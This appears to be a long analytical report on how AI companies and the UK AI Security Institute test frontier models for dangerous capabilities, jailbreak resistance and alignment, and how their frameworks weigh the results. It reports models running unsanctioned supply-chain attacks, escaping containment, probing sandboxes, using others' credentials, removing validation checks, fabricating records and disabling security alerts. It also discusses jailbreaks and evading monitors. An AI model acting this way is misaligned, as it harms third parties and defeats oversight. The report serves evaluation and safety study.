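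The participants' records suggest why models with strong benchmark scores didn't help them finish more work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to tell. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the virology test, using technical terms that a novice might not know. A high score may therefore be a better measure of how useful the model would be to an expert than to a novice.

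Before the trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. They overestimated both rates, and expected the AI group to do more than twice as well as the other group. This is one forecast of one imprecise trial, but it is a reason to be careful with an expert panel's rating of how much a model would help a novice.

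Other evidence points towards a larger effect. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarises two years of AISI's tests in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and reports that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Hong and colleagues' result on growing cells fits that description better than their result on the whole sequence does.

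Trials like this inevitably lag behind the models. When this one began in June 2025, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and they had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, the same month Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit people, give them enough time in the laboratory and assess the samples blind, and these steps take just as long when developers train new models faster. The results also become outdated as people get better at using AI and developers build easier tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

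A faster kind of study tests only planning. In the Amazon study mentioned earlier, Gupta and colleagues had 527 novices write attack plans for given scenarios. One group wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it, a second never used it, and a third used it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but not the science, so the result didn't count as material. A looser rule might have flagged chemistry too, which is a good reason to set the rule before seeing the data, as Gupta and colleagues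 did. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are still experts' estimates of what would work. Small samples are another common problem. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by RAND, an American research institute, which compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without models from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference (P = 0.64), but with 15 teams it could have detected only a very large effect.

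### Attacks on safeguards

If a company concludes that a model could help an attacker, the model's safeguards must withstand attack. Red teams can usually find a way past them, so it is more useful to measure how much work that takes. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

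Needing several hours of expert work to find a jailbreak might stop a student acting alone, but it wouldn't stop an organised group. If the jailbreak then circulates, only one person has to do that work. The effort required can also fall quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A product usually has several safeguards, and testers learn more by attacking them separately as well as together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, describes tests of the model with all of its production safeguards, with only the external biological classifiers switched off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own safeguards. The full product refused every request in a set about evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier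 OpenAI models had refused in the same set-up.

Testing only the finished product would have missed this, because the classifiers masked the model's failures to refuse. The problem would have mattered as soon as somebody bypassed the classifiers. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a pass on a new test, because OpenAI had just learned about this one. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. That may or may not be the same problem SecureBio found.

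Results also depend on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation, a model gets credit for *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, used 1,810 selected attacks to measure how often prompt injection could make a model do something harmful. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

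The 8.5% could describe two very different models. In one, every scenario is equally vulnerable and the attempts are independent, so each attempt has about a 0.6% chance of success and an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed in every scenario. In the other, 8.5% of the scenarios fail on the first attempt and the rest never fail, so more attempts would not help the attacker, and the developer would have a short list of faults to fix. Results for several numbers of attempts help to distinguish the two cases, and OpenAI plots them for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

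### AI systems as testers

An AI attacker can try far more attacks than a human team, and developers can use it for training as well as testing. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, produces attacks that the company uses to train its models to resist them. Since a model may learn to resist only GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI also tests with attackers it kept out of training, as it did with its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over a conversation, which suggests that at least some of the resistance extends to attackers not used in training.

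AI systems can also test for bad behaviour that occurs without any attack on the safeguards. In an automated audit, one model plays the user, and sometimes the tools and other people in the scene, while the model under test responds. A grader, usually another model, then reads the transcript. OpenAI runs similar tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its simulated users react to what the model says, so the conversation can develop in unscripted directions. The score covers every reply, because the model can respond badly partway through a conversation that ends well.

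People still choose where such a search begins and can steer it towards bad behaviour. OpenAI built one test around a simulated message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information. The developers repeatedly revised the scenario to elicit bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. The comparison may make Astra look better than it should if the developers revised the scenario based on Sol's responses, since a different scenario might elicit more bad behaviour from Astra.

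Adversarial scenarios are more informative when testers also change the conditions. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with unclear instructions and confusing permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases. When the model could see a policy explaining when to ask for approval, as it can by default for users, the rate fell to 7.4%. A clear instruction could therefore prevent most of these failures. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, so the policy prevented a much smaller share of its failures.

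The main doubt about automated audits is how much they miss. Even with the best set of tools, the AI investigator in the AuditBench experiments missed the hidden behaviour in about two-fifths of its attempts. More attempts help, but less than they would if the attempts were independent, because an agent that overlooks a behaviour once tends to overlook it again for the same reason. An auditor and a target from the same company may also share blind spots.

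### Tests by outside bodies

Outside testers depend on the developer for access. When a question requires it, OpenAI gives them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards or the model's chain of thought. The testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, checking for confidential information and accuracy. It offers to pay all testers regardless of what they find, though some decline payment.

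Testers can have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. This was enough time to find and fix the missing refusals, but far too little for a laboratory trial.

Outsiders sometimes check a company's method without repeating the work. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Few organisations outside the large AI companies had the resources to do the same, so OpenAI asked external reviewers to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A review like this can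 expose a bad experiment, but it relies on the company's own data.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release shows how much independent testing can add. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers and gave it a security task in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack software outside the task's scope. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

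Astra often requested permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the 29.2% may therefore come from a generous reading of its permissions. That can't fully explain the result, because Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

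OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. When OpenAI planted a shortcut beside very difficult hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. The results may differ because completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol may have failed at some attacks that Astra could finish. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often overall. Astra had probably learned to avoid the planted shortcuts but not supply-chain attacks, which nobody could have discovered from either test alone.

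AISI names simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, as the main limitation of its result. Signs that reveal a simulation can be hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

More realistic test conditions bring their own risks. In one AISI hacking challenge, OpenAI explains, the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. They had no explicit rules on how they could use it. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering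 it.

AISI ran Zero Energy, a capability test, without internet access and published the results in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the most sensitive part of the network without any login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

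GPT-6.2 Astra also needed less time and money, with a typical successful run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The task was easier than AISI had intended because a set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network also had no security staff to notice them, no cloud services and no real users, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. Even so, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results further.

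### What a clean result means

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model, and all of them fail. The success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

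For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy put the lower bound on its success rate at about 78% for that network under those conditions.

Even if testing bounds the success rate at 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts could have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Establishing a bound of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success, the same number as in the probe example. An AI attacker could make that many attempts, but a panel of virologists could not.

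The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and red-teamers' attempts seldom are. If a team words each of ten ideas in 30 ways, it makes 300 attempts. But if all the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the team has made only about ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is closer to 26%. The bound doesn't apply to a new idea, which may have a completely different chance of working, or to a later version of the model. Similarly, Astra used none of the planted shortcuts, but OpenAI treats this as limited evidence about other tasks because the shortcuts involved two services in one unusual kind of hacking challenge.

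A single red-teaming success is enough to prove that a failure exists, as when one jailbreak shows that the safeguards can be beaten. If a threshold concerns what a model can do, such proof can be most of what a company needs, especially in cybersecurity. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can provide this proof, but argue that it can't establish by itself whether a model helps novices in general, which requires a comparison group.

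A success also doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. Red-teamers choose attempts they expect to work, so their success rate depends on their skill as well as on the model. The rate in use depends on how often people try the same thing. If a jailbreak works half the time and one conversation in a million includes it, it will succeed about once in every two million conversations. If someone posts it online and one conversation in 10,000 then includes it, it will succeed 100 times as often, although the model hasn't changed.

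## How the written frameworks combine the evidence

By the end of testing, a company may have a benchmark score just above a cut-off, a sceptical expert panel, a probe that flags 1% of transcripts and a red team that failed 300 times. The published frameworks mostly specify the order in which the company collects these results and who reviews them. They leave people to judge how much weight each result should get. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework gives any type of test a numerical weight.

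### The texts in force

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

The existing thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. It said that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely matches the definition in the April 2025 text. OpenAI had expected in that text to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update.

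The Frontier Governance Framework hasn't replaced the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. From September onwards, the company also published posts on safety during training, the stages before a release and measuring alignment.

Companies borrow from each other's frameworks. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of its method for choosing which dangers to track, and notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. Similarities between frameworks are therefore weak evidence that several companies independently concluded that the same method is right.

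| Text or practice | Evidence that comes first | Evidence that comes later | How the company combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Automated tests with pre-set scores | Expert red-teaming, consultations, laboratory studies, outside evaluations | Overall judgement by an internal panel, which advises the leadership |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Automated tests with pre-set scores | Expert red-teaming, consultations, outside evaluations | Overall judgement, with safety margins of no stated size |
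| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Light automated checks, then early warning evaluations | Automated evaluations and red-teaming to assess the remaining risk | Alert thresholds that can draw on scores and expert assessments |
| Anthropic's practice in February 2026 | Automated tests with cut-offs | Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Overall judgement by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

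All three companies start with automated tests that take few resources to run. Activation probes do not appear in any row of the table because companies use them mainly to monitor models and check behavioural tests, and rarely to assess what a model can do.

### How OpenAI decides what a model can do

OpenAI has to estimate a model's ability before it can decide whether to test it. A new or changed deployment falls under its Preparedness Framework if it could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. That includes every frontier model meant for outside release, and any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only employees will use it. It also includes changes such as letting customers fine-tune an older model. OpenAI ordinarily requires nothing extra for a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model it has already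 found to be below High. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model within scope. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how the panel should interpret them. OpenAI describes the panel's finding as "informed by" the scores, but also as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The only example it gives of this other evidence is the methodological robustness of the results. OpenAI repeats both the phrase and the example almost word for word in the governance framework.

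In a hypothetical case, a model scores 77% on a virology test with an indicative threshold of 80%. According to the test report, the model's search tool crashed in a fifth of the runs and the answer key contains a few errors. The crashes probably lowered the score, while the errors could have moved it either way. A rule based only on the score would clear the model. OpenAI's panel can take the crashes into account and call for more testing, but the framework gives no guidance on how much weight the crashes should have.

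OpenAI attaches a condition to only one of the panel's findings. The panel may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its automated scores stayed under the indicative thresholds. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel can also clear a model that scored higher. A strict reading would forbid it, but the appeal to overall judgement suggests that the panel can, at least if a deep dive showed that the score was misleading.

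OpenAI runs deep dives second, to validate the results of its automated tests. The panel requests one when it needs more evidence, so experts may never examine a model with low scores. OpenAI partly compensates by running periodic deep dives to check the automated tests themselves. These could reveal that a test has stopped working, though perhaps only after OpenAI has used it to clear several models.

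The order also suits some dangers better than others. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, and testers can have it try both.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement are harder to test. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model can reach Critical by bringing about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI could confirm such a speed-up only from its own research record, months after the speed-up began. It calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading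 one, a superhuman research agent, which it could test for earlier.

OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting because much of the necessary expertise is secret. It therefore researches these risks and consults the US government, without setting High and Critical thresholds. A low score on unclassified questions would rule out very little of the risk.

### Safeguards as a set of claims

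Once a model is over a capability threshold, OpenAI shifts from assessing its capabilities to assessing whether the protections work. For each route to harm, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each works and an "efficacy threshold" it should meet. The framework lists claims the company might try to establish. In the table, the first three claims concern malicious users and the other five concern a misaligned model. The last column gives the kind of evidence that seems best suited to each claim.

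| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users can't get the dangerous help they need | Red-teaming of the finished product |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop misuse before it causes unacceptable harm | Error rates and response times of the monitors |
| Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it for severe harm | Checks on the users |
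| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Long agentic tasks |
| Value alignment | The model avoids causing harm in new situations, without instructions | Indirect tests and observation of real use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions that rule out harm | Tasks with unclear instructions |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them | Attempts to evade the monitors |
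| System architecture | The model lacks the channels it would need to cause harm | Attacks on the sandbox |

A company doesn't have to prove every claim completely, because one safeguard can make up for weaknesses in another. Suppose 10% of determined attackers get past a model's refusals, and in a separate test the monitors miss 5% of attackers. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, the share of attackers who get past both is:

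0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

But the trick that defeats the refusals, such as writing the request in code, may also make it harder for the monitors to recognise. If the monitors miss half of the attackers who get past the refusals, the share who get past both safeguards rises from 0.5% to 5%. Even if each safeguard does well in separate tests, a company can find this out only by attacking both together.

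OpenAI uses evidence about propensity mostly at this stage of the Preparedness Framework. It has no High or Critical threshold for deception. If a model over a threshold in biology, for example, also proves able and inclined to sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI requires the argument for those safeguards to hold even if the model behaves that way. If the model can carry out a long plan without human direction, OpenAI requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

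The panel can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It tries to make its requests as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards or tests because it can reuse earlier ones. This saves a lot of work, but a filter that stopped attacks written with last year's model may not stop those written with a newer one.

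Outside evidence is optional at both stages. OpenAI plans to use independent evaluators when they are available and it judges that a release warrants them, and the panel may ask for an independent expert opinion. That opinion is one part of the overall evidence, so it can't block a release on its own.

### What the law adds

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to document, for California's Senate Bill 53, how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks. The framework is also the public summary, for the EU's Code of Practice, of how OpenAI assesses and mitigates systemic risks and secures its models.

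The legal framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Even so, the upper two of its three biology tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical, so the company can presumably use the same tests for both documents.

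The lower two biology tiers would be hard to tell apart with a fixed test. A Tier 1 model may give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures. A Tier 2 model gives help similar to talking with an expert, which enables someone to troubleshoot successfully. Both models could answer the same written questions correctly. They differ in whether a novice can act on the answers, and showing that requires an expert's judgement or an uplift study.

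OpenAI assesses these risks using model tests, outside research, market analysis, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. For harmful manipulation, such as an influence campaign, it thinks monitoring and other protections around the model may work better than tests before release. This is plausible, because each message in a campaign can look harmless and the damage depends on how many people the campaign reaches.

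The higher a model's true tier for loss of control, the less useful the tests are for placing it there. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. With a Tier 3 model, monitoring can't reliably detect evasion or rule it out. A clean result could therefore come from a harmless model or from a very capable one that hid its behaviour. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

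OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For example, if the justification relied on a model losing track of its work after a few hours, a better scaffold could undermine it. Later reviewers can use the record to watch for such changes.

OpenAI also has to keep its assessments of models covered by the EU rules up to date. It revises its report on a model if further training, wider use or a serious incident materially undermines the original case, and it considers at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI may also run lighter tests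 between full assessments, for example when it updates a model.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind also begins with automated tests, but it sets its alert thresholds a margin below the critical level. It can also base an alert on expert assessments, which helps when a test has saturated.

The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them:

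alert threshold ≤ critical score − (monthly improvement × months between assessments)

Suppose a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 4 points a month and a company runs a full assessment every three months. The alert threshold should be no higher than 80 − (4 × 3) = 68. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, a model that scores 67 at one assessment could reach 91 by the next without having triggered the alert. The company would need to lower the threshold to 56 or test more often.

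The calculation is hypothetical, and few real tests have a score that corresponds so neatly to a critical level. But it shows that an alert threshold includes a forecast of progress. Better elicitation can also use up the margin suddenly, since a new scaffold may add several months' worth of improvement without further training.

Google DeepMind uses automated evaluations and red-teaming to assess the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. OpenAI may also use expert red-teamers earlier, as one form of deep dive into what a model can do. This difference matters when a model scores poorly because the automated tests didn't cover the right things. An expert who is free to choose what to test might notice the problem before the company decides that the model needs no special safeguards.

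### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic used to rely heavily on rule-out tests. By February 2026, when it rewrote its policy, its models had saturated or passed most of them, so fewer and fewer results clearly showed whether a model was over the threshold. Under a policy built around such tests, Anthropic would have had to either treat every new model as over the threshold or keep writing harder tests as fast as it released models.

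A Risk Report avoids this choice by estimating overall risk, which can draw on evidence that has no natural cut-off, such as experience with earlier models. The estimate can also account for safeguards, since a model with dangerous knowledge may add little risk if hardly anyone can access that knowledge.

An overall estimate of risk is better suited to models that have become too capable for the tests, but it is harder to check than a score, which anyone can compare with a cut-off. To check the estimate, a reader needs to know how much each piece of evidence changed it and what would have changed it further. Two careful people could also reach different estimates from the same evidence, and their disagreement is harder to settle without an agreed cut-off.

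### OpenAI's three kinds of evidence about alignment

The frameworks focus mostly on what models can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) gives a fuller account of how the company studies what models tend to do. OpenAI argues that it can't claim progress in alignment unless it can measure it, and describes three approaches.

The first is static evaluation of known risks. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, detect regressions and check whether a fix has worked. These tests cover only problems and settings chosen in advance, and a model can learn to recognise their patterns and adjust its answers to score well.

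The second is observation during training and use. OpenAI divides this into monitoring training, monitoring its own employees' use, and deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. Observation gives the best idea of how often something happens in ordinary work, but monitoring employees' use reveals a problem only after the model has caused it.

The third is adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine adds that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

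Another case OpenAI described shows why it needs all three. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. This behavior might have earned full marks on a test of whether models obey users. Now that OpenAI knows about the problem, it can write a fixed test with many similar instructions to see whether the next model does better, and search its logs to find out how common the mistake is.

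Each approach therefore measures something different, so their results should not be averaged. For example, an audit might produce a bad action in 12 of 1,000 attempts, a simulation might find 3 cases in 100,000 conversations, and a fixed test of the same behaviour might give a failure rate of 20%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the audit and the fixed test both concentrate on situations where the model is likely to fail, while the simulation is closer to an estimate of how often users will see the problem. The average of the three rates, about 7%, would not be a useful measure of how the model behaves in those situations or of how often users see the problem.

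According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, OpenAI concludes that combining the methods gives more convincing evidence than any one method alone. This is true to the extent that the methods have different weaknesses. But a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results of fixed tests, audits and simulations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Monitoring of real use is the least exposed to this problem.

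OpenAI asks its panel to consider how robust each result is, so the quality of the tests also needs checking. In November 2026, the company agreed to let Transluce, a research organisation that investigates the behaviour of AI systems, examine some of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work at OpenAI's offices and review how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce plans to share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public. Six weeks should be enough to find badly designed tests, but probably not to establish how well the good ones predict real behaviour.

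### Different evidence at different stages

OpenAI comes closest to stating an order of importance when it describes which protections it relies on before and after release. In November 2026, it said it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls on the system around it become more important.

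The evidence should change in the same way. While a model is in a sandbox without live internet access, the most important tests are attempts to break out of the sandbox, and a modest amount of evidence about alignment may be enough. Once the model works on a customer's computer with access to files and accounts, safety depends more on its good behaviour, so more evidence about alignment is needed. OpenAI also measures "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

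OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve. The company doubts that it can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

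Unlike an overall judgement, a safety case would let a reader see which evidence supports which claim. If a sandbox test were faulty, reviewers would know which part of the argument had failed. With an overall judgement, they may not be able to tell whether the fault changed the panel's decision.

The Hugging Face breach shows the risk of letting one kind of evidence decide whether a company collects another. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Because of that low estimate, OpenAI skipped the monitoring that might have corrected it. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Its activation classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity,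 and they require roughly 20% more computation. The rule still depends on a judgement of capability, but its threshold is well below Astra's level, so a moderate underestimate is less likely to leave a dangerous model unmonitored.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds that all developers could share. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each level of capability. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which they describe as their closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th token a probability of *p*ᵢ, then:

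perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2, and lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity for any text with little compute, and it never reaches a ceiling as scores on a set of questions do, because some text always remains hard to predict.

Perplexity would be a poor substitute for the thresholds in the current frameworks, because it measures general skill and can't show whether a model would help a novice grow a virus. Companies would also have to agree on a common text, make sure that no model had seen it in training, and agree on a common unit, since models divide text into tokens differently.

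Altman and Brockman want to prioritize monitorability at the first threshold. Under their plan, the perplexity score would only determine when a developer has to stop. To continue, the developer would have to show that it can still monitor the model.

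## How the evidence was weighed in published decisions

Companies rarely say how much each test counted towards a decision, but their system cards and announcements contain enough detail to reconstruct some decisions. Five cases since May 2025 show what companies did when a test was saturated, when two kinds of evidence conflicted, or when they couldn't tell whether a model was over a threshold.

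### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary designation

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, which covers helping people with basic scientific training. It tested the model on long virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about bioweapons, evading DNA suppliers' screening, and several sets of biology research questions. Experts red-teamed the model, and the company ran uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon.

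After weighing this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave people the kind of help the threshold describes, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. This is a precautionary designation, in which a company treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it.

A comparison of costs explains the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model without the safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The company should add them when:

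p × L > C

If *L* is 100 times *C*, a probability just above 1% is enough. Outsiders can therefore infer little about *p* from the designation. Anthropic would probably have made the same decision about Opus 4 whether it put *p* at 5% or 90%.

How much protection the designation provides depends on the standards it triggers. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets access, classifiers that filter prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the results, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A separate security standard protects the model's weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, the month of the Opus 4 decision, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant that the designation required slightly less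 protection than it would have a few weeks earlier.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which would put it over the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model had passed most of the cut-offs on the automated tests. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, this might have been enough to treat the model as over the threshold. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

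The most important of these assessments seems to have been a survey of Anthropic's employees. thezvi writes that the company couldn't use its rule-out methods for autonomous research and went ahead based on the survey, which he found alarming.

The threshold describes a job at Anthropic, so a survey of the people who do or supervise that job draws on knowledge that no test covers. But employees have an interest in the release, and they know the model only through the tools and tasks they use.

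For example, suppose a model is over the threshold, but only one employee in five has used it in a way that would reveal this. If the company asks 20 employees who work independently, the chance that none of them has noticed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If all 20 use the model in the same way, that chance is 80%, because either all of them have noticed or none has. Unanimous answers from one team are therefore much weaker evidence than the same answers from people who work independently.

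The company should also find out why a lone dissenter disagreed before counting the answers. One "yes" out of 20 can matter more in ruling out a capability than in an opinion poll, because it may come from the only person who gave the model a week's work and let it finish.

According to thezvi, the new Takeoff Intel team evaluated the model, and the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised its work. The result then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and finally to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Several people could therefore object to the decision, but most of them worked for the same company as the people in the survey.

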